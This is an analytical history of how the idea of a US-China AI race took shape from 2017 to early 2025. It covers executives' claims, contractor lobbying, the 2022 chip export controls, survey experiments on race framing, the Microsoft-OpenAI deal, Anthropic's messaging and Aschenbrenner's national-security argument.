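In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a race to that year. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They expected the contest to matter at least as much as the space race.

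Vladimir Putin made a bolder claim the same year, when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, observed that this view had become common in the world's capitals. By then, more than a dozen governments had announced AI initiatives, and the Pentagon had an AI strategy. Putin was describing the prize for leading in AI in general, and he was not raising money for a start-up. American executives repeated an idea that governments were already spreading.

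Some Washington analysts resisted the idea of an AI arms race. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear weapon. No country won a race for electricity, and if AI resembles it, a country that comes second can still benefit and catch up, so it has much less reason to take risks than if the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. A year later, CNAS's *Killer Apps* argued that the story of an AI arms race misread the risks of the technology and added new ones. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) started from a declaration by Andrew Yang in a Democratic presidential debate and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation with China.

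### Zuckerberg in the Senate

In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that worked under different rules.

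Zuckerberg was talking about AI in general, and his example was a product that companies already sold. He wanted the government to leave his company alone, not to spend more or move faster, and he used competition with China as a patriotic reason. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His change of tone suggests that the argument was convenient, though Chinese competition was real and he could have sincerely believed what he said.

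It is hard to say whether the testimony changed anything. Congress had been slow to regulate internet companies long before anyone mentioned Chinese facial recognition, so its later caution is weak evidence that Zuckerberg persuaded it.

### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a *New Yorker* profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. This was the most direct claim of a national race to AGI in these years, but it became public only when the profile was published in 2026.

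Altman made the claim repeatedly, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises the profile. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Futurism's paraphrase, that Altman had made it all up, goes further than the official's words, because Altman could have heard a rumour, believed it and used it to sell.

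Altman gave the profile's reporters numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Transformer also recounts the episode but includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI on this point. The harshest judgement comes from one official and became public about nine years after the meetings.

Still, the story fits OpenAI's own documents, which show that in the summer of 2017 the founders were seeking far more money than donors would give, and Greg Brockman was sketching a later "government project". A Chinese crash programme would have given Washington a strong reason to fund such a project.

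Altman's pitch to officials presented AGI as a prize and described a race to win it. The officials asked for evidence and found none, and OpenAI raised its billions from private investors. The pitch did not start a government race, at least directly. Nobody has shown whether it led some officials to take later claims about China more seriously.

### Contractors and the commission

Defence companies had an interest in persuading the Pentagon to buy more AI. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, both pushed for a bigger budget to counter China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brings new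 technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". Both were talking about military AI, and neither mentioned AGI in these remarks.

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Transformer sets this increase beside the companies' lobbying and their contracts, which include a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022 and up to $10 billion for Palantir. The dates weaken the connection. Wang testified in July 2023, so his testimony can't have won Scale the 2022 deal, and Palantir's agreement dates from 2025. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to want AI. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when asking technology companies to work with the military.

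The National Security Commission on AI gave the contractors' case official backing. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and defence, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI companies and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The warning and recommendations concern AI in general.

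Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders", and some of the commission's proposals would have brought business to the industry. But the government didn't follow all the commission's advice. If the figures are comparable, the Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled in three years, well short of the fivefold rise the commission proposed.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Her remark supports the critics, because it explains why so many companies used the argument. But it also suggests that hostility to China already existed. If mentioning China can win support for anything, officials may have been ready to spend on AI without hearing executives describe its world-changing power.

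### The October 2022 export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This was the most important government action of the period, and it came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

According to Transformer, Biden's chip policy came partly from a fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The best evidence for 2022 is the backgrounds of the officials involved. *WIRED*, as cited by Transformer, traced the key work on the chip controls to officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and had then worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others,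 Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also held White House technology posts.

Ideas about superintelligence could therefore have reached the policy without going through company executives. But an official's previous job doesn't prove why he supported a rule. The Commerce Department publicly justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and didn't mention AGI. Schmidt's commission had already recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment without relying on AGI. Transformer also reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which is too late to explain the October rules. The prospect of better Chinese missiles and surveillance would have been a good enough reason to support the same controls.

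Transformer has ties to both sides of this story. It discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded the research centre where these officials had worked, so the article criticises its own funder's network. The article's writer also worked on the underlying research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longstanding critic of race rhetoric.

The controls could also have affected a race in either direction. They could have slowed one competitor and given the leader more room for safety, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, or increased the enmity that makes both sides take less care.

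### The danger of calling it a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written the paper by November 2017, months after China published its national AI plan. They worried that competition would encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and governance, and could increase the risk of conflict.

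Rhetoric about a rival can do harm even if the rival isn't racing, because people act on what they believe. If the officials who met Altman had believed his claim about a Chinese crash programme, the United States might have funded one to match it, even though its own agencies couldn't find the Chinese programme. China would then have had a real reason to respond, and each government could have cited the other's spending as proof that it had been right.

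Politicians who believe they are in a race may reject safety rules as a handicap and treat talks with the other side as naive, even if their government never starts such a programme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race narrative as a political tool that limits regulation at home and leaves international initiatives weak.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers and China's stated ambitions. This makes their advice harder to follow, because a researcher who describes real competition may intensify it, but staying quiet leaves the public misinformed. They looked for ways to describe the development of AI that would encourage collaboration instead. They identified the danger that rhetoric could intensify competition, but didn't measure how often it does.

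### Testing the argument on the public

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether reading about an arms race changes what people want their government to do. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe preregistered their analysis and weighted the answers to represent the adult population.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional texts, which appear in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*:

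- The nationalist text argued that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China and should work with technology companies on military AI. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official on "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risks text warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, leading to an automated escalation with cyber and nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that national competition over AI was the "most likely cause of World War Three".
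- The common-humanity text repeated the same warning word for word. It replaced Musk with Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The averages in the table come from the published weighted answers and exclude people who answered "I don't know".

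| Extra text | People | Agree: invest | Average: invest | Agree: cooperate | Average: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risks text had a detectable effect, a small reduction in support for military investment. The average score fell by about 0.2 on a scale four points wide, and the share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27%, which appears to be the relative fall in the average score, but they call the decrease slight in their summary.

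Musk's warning made people slightly less keen on a race, which is evidence against the view that warnings from technology executives always feed one. But the evidence is weak. The common-humanity text contained the same description of catastrophe and had no detectable effect. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the fear. The result could also be due to chance. Three texts and two questions give six comparisons, and even if none of the texts had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

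Every group in the experiment had just read that an arms race was beginning, including the group given no extra text. The experiment therefore compared only different arguments about a race, and the failure of the nationalist text doesn't prove that race framing is harmless. None of the texts mentioned AGI, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to the claim that the first country to build it will dominate the world.

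Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between support for one and support for the other was −0.05, so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China.

### Later polls and experiments

Large randomised experiments on race framing from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a randomised experiment with only 42 people, recruited from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Both groups then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. The scenario may have raised the estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, chance could easily produce a sizeable difference. People who expect cooperation also don't necessarily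 favour it.

In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons, and 39% supported developing them. Support rose to 53% if another country was doing so, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). This 14-point change is far larger than any in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. Gallup's question asked people to suppose that a rival was already building the weapons, while the experiment's nationalist text mostly urged readers to support more spending. People's beliefs about what a rival is doing may matter more than being urged to compete, as they do in the simple contest models. But if the same people answered both versions of Gallup's question, they could see exactly what had changed, and some may have adjusted their answers because of it.

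Other polls point the other way. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if they might mean giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*. Yet Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Among those with a view on which country is ahead, far more choose China than the United States. People seem to want both safety and the lead, much as they did in 2018, and which one they express depends on how the question is worded.

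### From the public to officials and executives

An experiment like Zhang and Dafoe's can show that a short text changed what a sample of the public said a few minutes later, which matters if politicians follow public opinion. It doesn't show whether the change lasts, or what happens to people who hear the same argument every week for years.

Officials differ from survey respondents in ways that could make them easier or harder to persuade. They can ask for evidence, as they did with Altman, and they have intelligence agencies to check it. But they also meet lobbyists, depend on colleagues who may share one view of China, and risk blame if they dismiss a threat that turns out to be real. We could infer little about a policy that three or four people wrote from a tiny average effect on the public. RAND's exercises on responses to AGI resembled the real decision more closely than surveys did.

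Surveys of officials are rarer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI was higher in 2023, and officials were less optimistic about its effects on the economy and democracy. Many executives issued warnings between the two surveys, but ChatGPT also came out, and the comparison can't separate the two influences. The surveys also cover only local officials, who don't set chip policy or the Pentagon's budget.

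Opinion research is even less informative about executives. Chief executives decide how fast to move with investors' money and their own fortunes at stake, and the few people in that position are unlikely to take part in a randomised trial. Private messages and spending records are better evidence of what motivates them, but the only public record of Altman's meetings with intelligence officials is a few quotations.

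## Investors, rival companies and public warnings, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft refused OpenAI's request for more computing in early 2018, then invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019. Microsoft's executives heard large claims about AGI both times. Two court cases have since made many of their emails public, including some they sent one another between the refusal and the investment.

### Microsoft's change of mind

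In August 2017 Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that OpenAI's attempt to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2 would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reported that Microsoft's cloud executives thought the computing would cost too much. OpenAI took the project to Google.

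By January 2018 OpenAI wanted another $35 million to $50 million in computing credits. Nadella told colleagues that, from what Musk was "telling everyone", OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical", according to PC Gamer. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of a breakthrough. Nadella also complained that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, according to Arab News' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding*.

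Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suspected that OpenAI was working on games to show how AI could "crush humans" because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power. If Horvitz was right, the project was partly a warning. It failed as a sales pitch. A chief executive heard the claims about AGI and did not act on them, though he could easily have afforded to.

Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he admitted he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. He became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train language models with Google's. Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though Google had published the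 design. Google had meanwhile put such models into its products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted to invest. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment. Scott and Hood then asked the board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build.

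Gates opposed the deal and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Nadella testified that he and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected Microsoft to make most of its money from the deal by selling cloud computing to OpenAI.

The companies' joint press release, by contrast, quoted Altman calling AGI "the most important technological development in human history" (Microsoft, 2019). In his statement, Nadella called AI "one of the most transformative technologies of our time" and didn't mention AGI. In *Microsoft Invests In Artificial General Intelligence*, Dunn and Murray (2019) took the investment as a sign that Microsoft was looking to the far future.

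Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is strong evidence that it wasn't paying for AGI itself. Its first agreements gave it no rights to technology developed after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), and it got those rights only in 2025. OpenAI (2019) defined AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, and planned to license only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2019) that licensing was a way to pay for building AGI.

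Most of Scott's four-page email is redacted, so he may have discussed AGI there. Talk about AGI could also have influenced Microsoft indirectly. The "scale of their ambition" at the three laboratories impressed Scott, who thought it drove everything from data centres to chip design. DeepMind and OpenAI had that ambition because their founders wanted to build AGI. So belief in AGI may have helped produce the results that finally persuaded Microsoft, even though the belief itself hadn't persuaded its executives.

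Microsoft was racing in the strict sense, because it spent more out of fear that Google would pull further ahead. Within six months of their deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### Anthropic's warning and its pitch

Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. At its launch, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to make AI "more capable, general, and reliable". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. He had funded research on existential risk for years and had been an early investor in DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested.

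Anthropic raised a further $580 million in 2022, which it said would fund research on the safety of large models. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a donor to AI safety, led that round. These investments are the clearest case between 2019 and 2023 of people funding another competitor partly because they feared AI. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, since none of the three investors has published his reasons for investing, but ordinary investors had little reason to back a company with no product.

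In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic predicted that AI might match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It warned that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or countries would deploy untrustworthy systems, with possibly catastrophic results. Anthropic still planned to keep building some of the most advanced models. It argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that nobody could prove large models were dangerous without having one to study.

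Anthropic accepted that safety research might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but said it had shown restraint with its chatbot, Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for research instead of releasing it, and began to offer Claude to customers only once other public systems had nearly caught up. This is Anthropic's own account, but holding Claude back would have been costly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and took the lead in the market.

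Anthropic's message to investors differed from *Core views*. A month after *Core views*, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising document, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised TechCrunch's report. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as any then available. It wrote that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

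This is a prize claim with a deadline, which gives investors a reason to invest now. It is hard to reconcile with a public warning about competitive races. A defender of Anthropic could answer that a careful company needs a large lead to slow down safely, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. "Anyone" could also have meant only newcomers, if Anthropic intended to keep pace with OpenAI without overtaking it. But an investor asked for hundreds of millions of dollars would more naturally take "anyone" to include OpenAI.

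One reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, had already made a similar complaint in a comment on the March essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. The reader recalled an Anthropic employee explaining that the company wanted to stay near the front but not lead, to avoid accelerating a race. The reader thought OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress anyway by competing with each other.

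It is unclear whether the prize claim helped Anthropic raise any money. When Anthropic wrote the document, one confidential investor had already provided half of the $300 million it was seeking. When the round closed in May at $450 million, Anthropic quoted Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the round, praising its "mission to build reliable and honest AI systems". Such public praise reveals little about what an investor thought in private, and investors are used to start-ups promising an unbeatable lead.

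### ChatGPT and the rush to release

Most of the companies' acceleration came before the best-known warnings.

| Date | Products and money | Public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI start negotiating a new investment | |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Google's managers declare a "code red" | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI | |
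| 6–7 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard; Microsoft launches a new Bing | |
| 8 March | | Anthropic publishes *Core views* |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude | |
| 22 March | | Open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| April | Google merges Google Brain with DeepMind | |
| 16 May | | Altman testifies to the Senate |
| 30 May | | Statement on AI Risk |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI | |

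OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology, and two of its board members learned of the launch from Twitter. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In late January, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people because it had run out of computing capacity. ChatGPT's popularity gave rivals clearer evidence of demand than any speech about AGI could have.

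Google had the most to lose, since a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens a business built on search advertising. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google was moving staff from other projects to respond. Google had kept its own conversational model, LaMDA, from general release, and executives told staff that month that a chatbot that gave bad answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google still brought out a chatbot, Bard. When Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, investors cut about $100 billion from the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a day.

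When Nadella announced at the Bing launch that "the race starts today", he was talking about search. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Altman had told staff in 2022 that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive. In April of that year, Nadella wrote in an email, which GeekWire describes, that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. A board memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, a figure that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls a target. A sevenfold return on that much money would be excellent, but $92 billion is tiny compared with the value of a technology that would let its owner dominate the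 world.

Some evidence suggests that the rush made companies less careful. In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the company from releasing a chatbot because they thought its statements were inaccurate and dangerous. It also quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

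The spring 2023 warnings came too late to have caused Google's alarm, the Bing launch or the $10 billion investment, but earlier talk could still have had an effect. Warnings about superintelligence had helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and OpenAI released a chatbot while Google was holding back its own, LaMDA. Without OpenAI, Google might have held LaMDA back for longer. Someone else could have released a similar product, since Google had published the transformer design in 2017 and Anthropic had a working chatbot by mid-2022. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so its chatbot is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

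### From the pause letter to xAI

The pause letter of March 2023 described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", as Contrary Research quotes it. Musk was among the more than 1,000 people who signed. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. When he announced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but didn't think a pause was realistic. Altman had made the same argument to him in 2015. Musk had believed AI was dangerous since at least 2014, and he also objected to what he saw as ChatGPT's political bias, so the 2023 warnings probably added little to his reasons for starting another laboratory.

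Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

Fear was also common inside the companies. Kevin Roose spent time at Anthropic that summer for *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023) and found employees scared of what they were building. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told him that some of them expected AI as capable as a college-educated person within five to ten years.

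### Whether warnings work as advertising

Critics argue that a company warning about extinction is also boasting about its product, because only a very powerful machine could kill everyone. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a version of this argument days after the pause letter. They said the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

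The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" a "pitch deck too". It argues that warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history also appeals strongly to investors, and that claiming to be the responsible company helps a company stand out from its competitors. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) similarly suggests that withholding a model as too powerful could benefit a company preparing to sell shares.

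Many signatories of the 2023 statement were not selling AI products. Yoshua Bengio was a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Several of the executives had also held these views before they had products. In 2011, Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Altman wrote about superhuman machine intelligence before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, while at Google.

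This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the danger to attract customers, but the warnings may still have worked as advertising. A sincere statement can raise an investor's estimate of AGI's value as much as a cynical one, and an endorsement from Hinton, who had nothing to gain, might be more persuasive than anything a chief executive says.

The companies' defenders also point out that frightening voters is a risky way to sell a product, since they may demand regulation. Governments did respond in 2023. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. But none of these measures stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

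In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta gave its models away and would have suffered under such rules. *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, which suggests it welcomed some regulation but resisted rules that would affect its existing business.

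The best test of the advertising argument is whether investors, in their own documents, gave the danger as a reason to invest. Microsoft's released emails contain no such reason, and AGI talk did not sway its executives in 2018. Anthropic's first backers may well have invested because of the danger, but they were worried about AI before the company existed. The argument therefore has some support in the case of a small group of wealthy believers, but very little in the case of the large companies that put in most of the money up to mid-2023.

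### Grace's thin ice

The day after the extinction statement, *Time* published an essay by Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She argued that AI isn't an arms race. In an arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but if people lose control of advanced AI, the AI wins and everyone else loses. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with great riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone.

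Her argument depends on haste making disaster more likely, an effect the simple contest described earlier left out. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one sprints and 18% if both do. A company that sprints alone has a 90% chance of winning. The table uses these invented numbers to show one company's expected result for a small and a large disaster.

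| Choices | Disaster costs each company 100 | Disaster costs each company 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 | 29 |
| It sprints, rival careful | 71 | −19 |
| It is careful, rival sprints | −1 | −91 |
| Both sprint | 23 | −139 |

If the disaster would be small, each company does better by sprinting, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were careful. If the disaster would be large, each company does better by being careful, even if its rival sprints. In this version, an honest warning could end the race by persuading both companies that the disaster would be large.

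The safer-hands argument undoes this. Suppose a company accepts that the disaster would be large but thinks its own sprint would add only one percentage point of risk. If its rival is careful, it expects 57 from sprinting and 29 from staying careful. If its rival sprints, it expects −66 from sprinting and −91 from staying careful, so it sprints in both cases. Grace also described this reasoning, with a person on the ice who bets that he can step more carefully than Bob, who might make a run for it anyway.

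Her argument applies less well to the winter of 2022–23. Google's executives worried about the company's reputation and search business, and a manager deciding whether to release Bard had little reason to think it might end the world.

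## The national security case for AGI, 2024 to early 2025

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that AI could cause human extinction. By the end of 2024 two of them, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had also argued in print that the United States and its allies must keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI. A former OpenAI researcher made the same case in much more detail, and a commission that advises Congress called for a national programme to build AGI first.

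### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked documents, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of lecture slides. That June he published a long essay, also called *Situational Awareness*. He was never an AI company executive, but he had a financial interest in AGI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) introduced him as the founder of an investment firm focused on it.

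The essay's national security chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins by arguing that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists, who could complete decades of military research in a few years. Aschenbrenner's example of what such a lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved quickly enough. Nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, he argues, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

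Aschenbrenner then argued that China could catch up. In 2024 its best models matched only the second tier of American laboratories, but it could make chips that he estimated had two to three times worse performance per dollar than Nvidia's. Over a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He argued that it could also steal what it lacked. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his prediction that, without better security, American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

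Aschenbrenner described a Chinese race for AGI as something that would begin "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", not as something already under way, and he advised Washington to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He expected Beijing to take notice once AI companies were earning huge revenues and building trillion-dollar computing clusters. He also wanted the United States to build those clusters, so by his own reasoning, his plan for staying ahead of China would help bring China into the race.

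He argued that losing would be terrible because a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. Robots programmed to obey would remove that danger, and AI could monitor every citizen for disloyalty.

Of his arguments, the one about safety most directly turns a warning into a reason to hurry. He accepted that controlling superintelligence would be hard, and that developers might have to stop for six months at a critical point or divert much of their computing power to safety research. As in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a country two years ahead could do either and keep its lead, while a country two months ahead would probably press on. But leads in that model arise by chance. A country that deliberately tries to widen its lead may provoke its rival into speeding up, and so spend money without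 gaining time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that believed superintelligence was dangerous would also believe in the power it offered. The arms treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But he thought a secret superintelligence programme could give one country a decisive advantage. He preferred to negotiate after it was clear that the United States would win the race. It would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on who could build superintelligence.

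### Altman's two futures and Amodei's "entente"

On 25 July 2024, the *Washington Post* published "Who will control the future of AI?", an article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a summary in Fortune, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), Altman argued that the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, or AI that authoritarian governments would use to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that there was "no third option". As evidence of what those governments wanted, he cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark and China's 2030 goal.

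Altman proposed tighter security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set rules. OpenAI needed both the data centres and the power whether or not China was a threat. *The Future of AI* (Losey, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Altman asked policymakers to work with the private sector to build the data centres and power plants.

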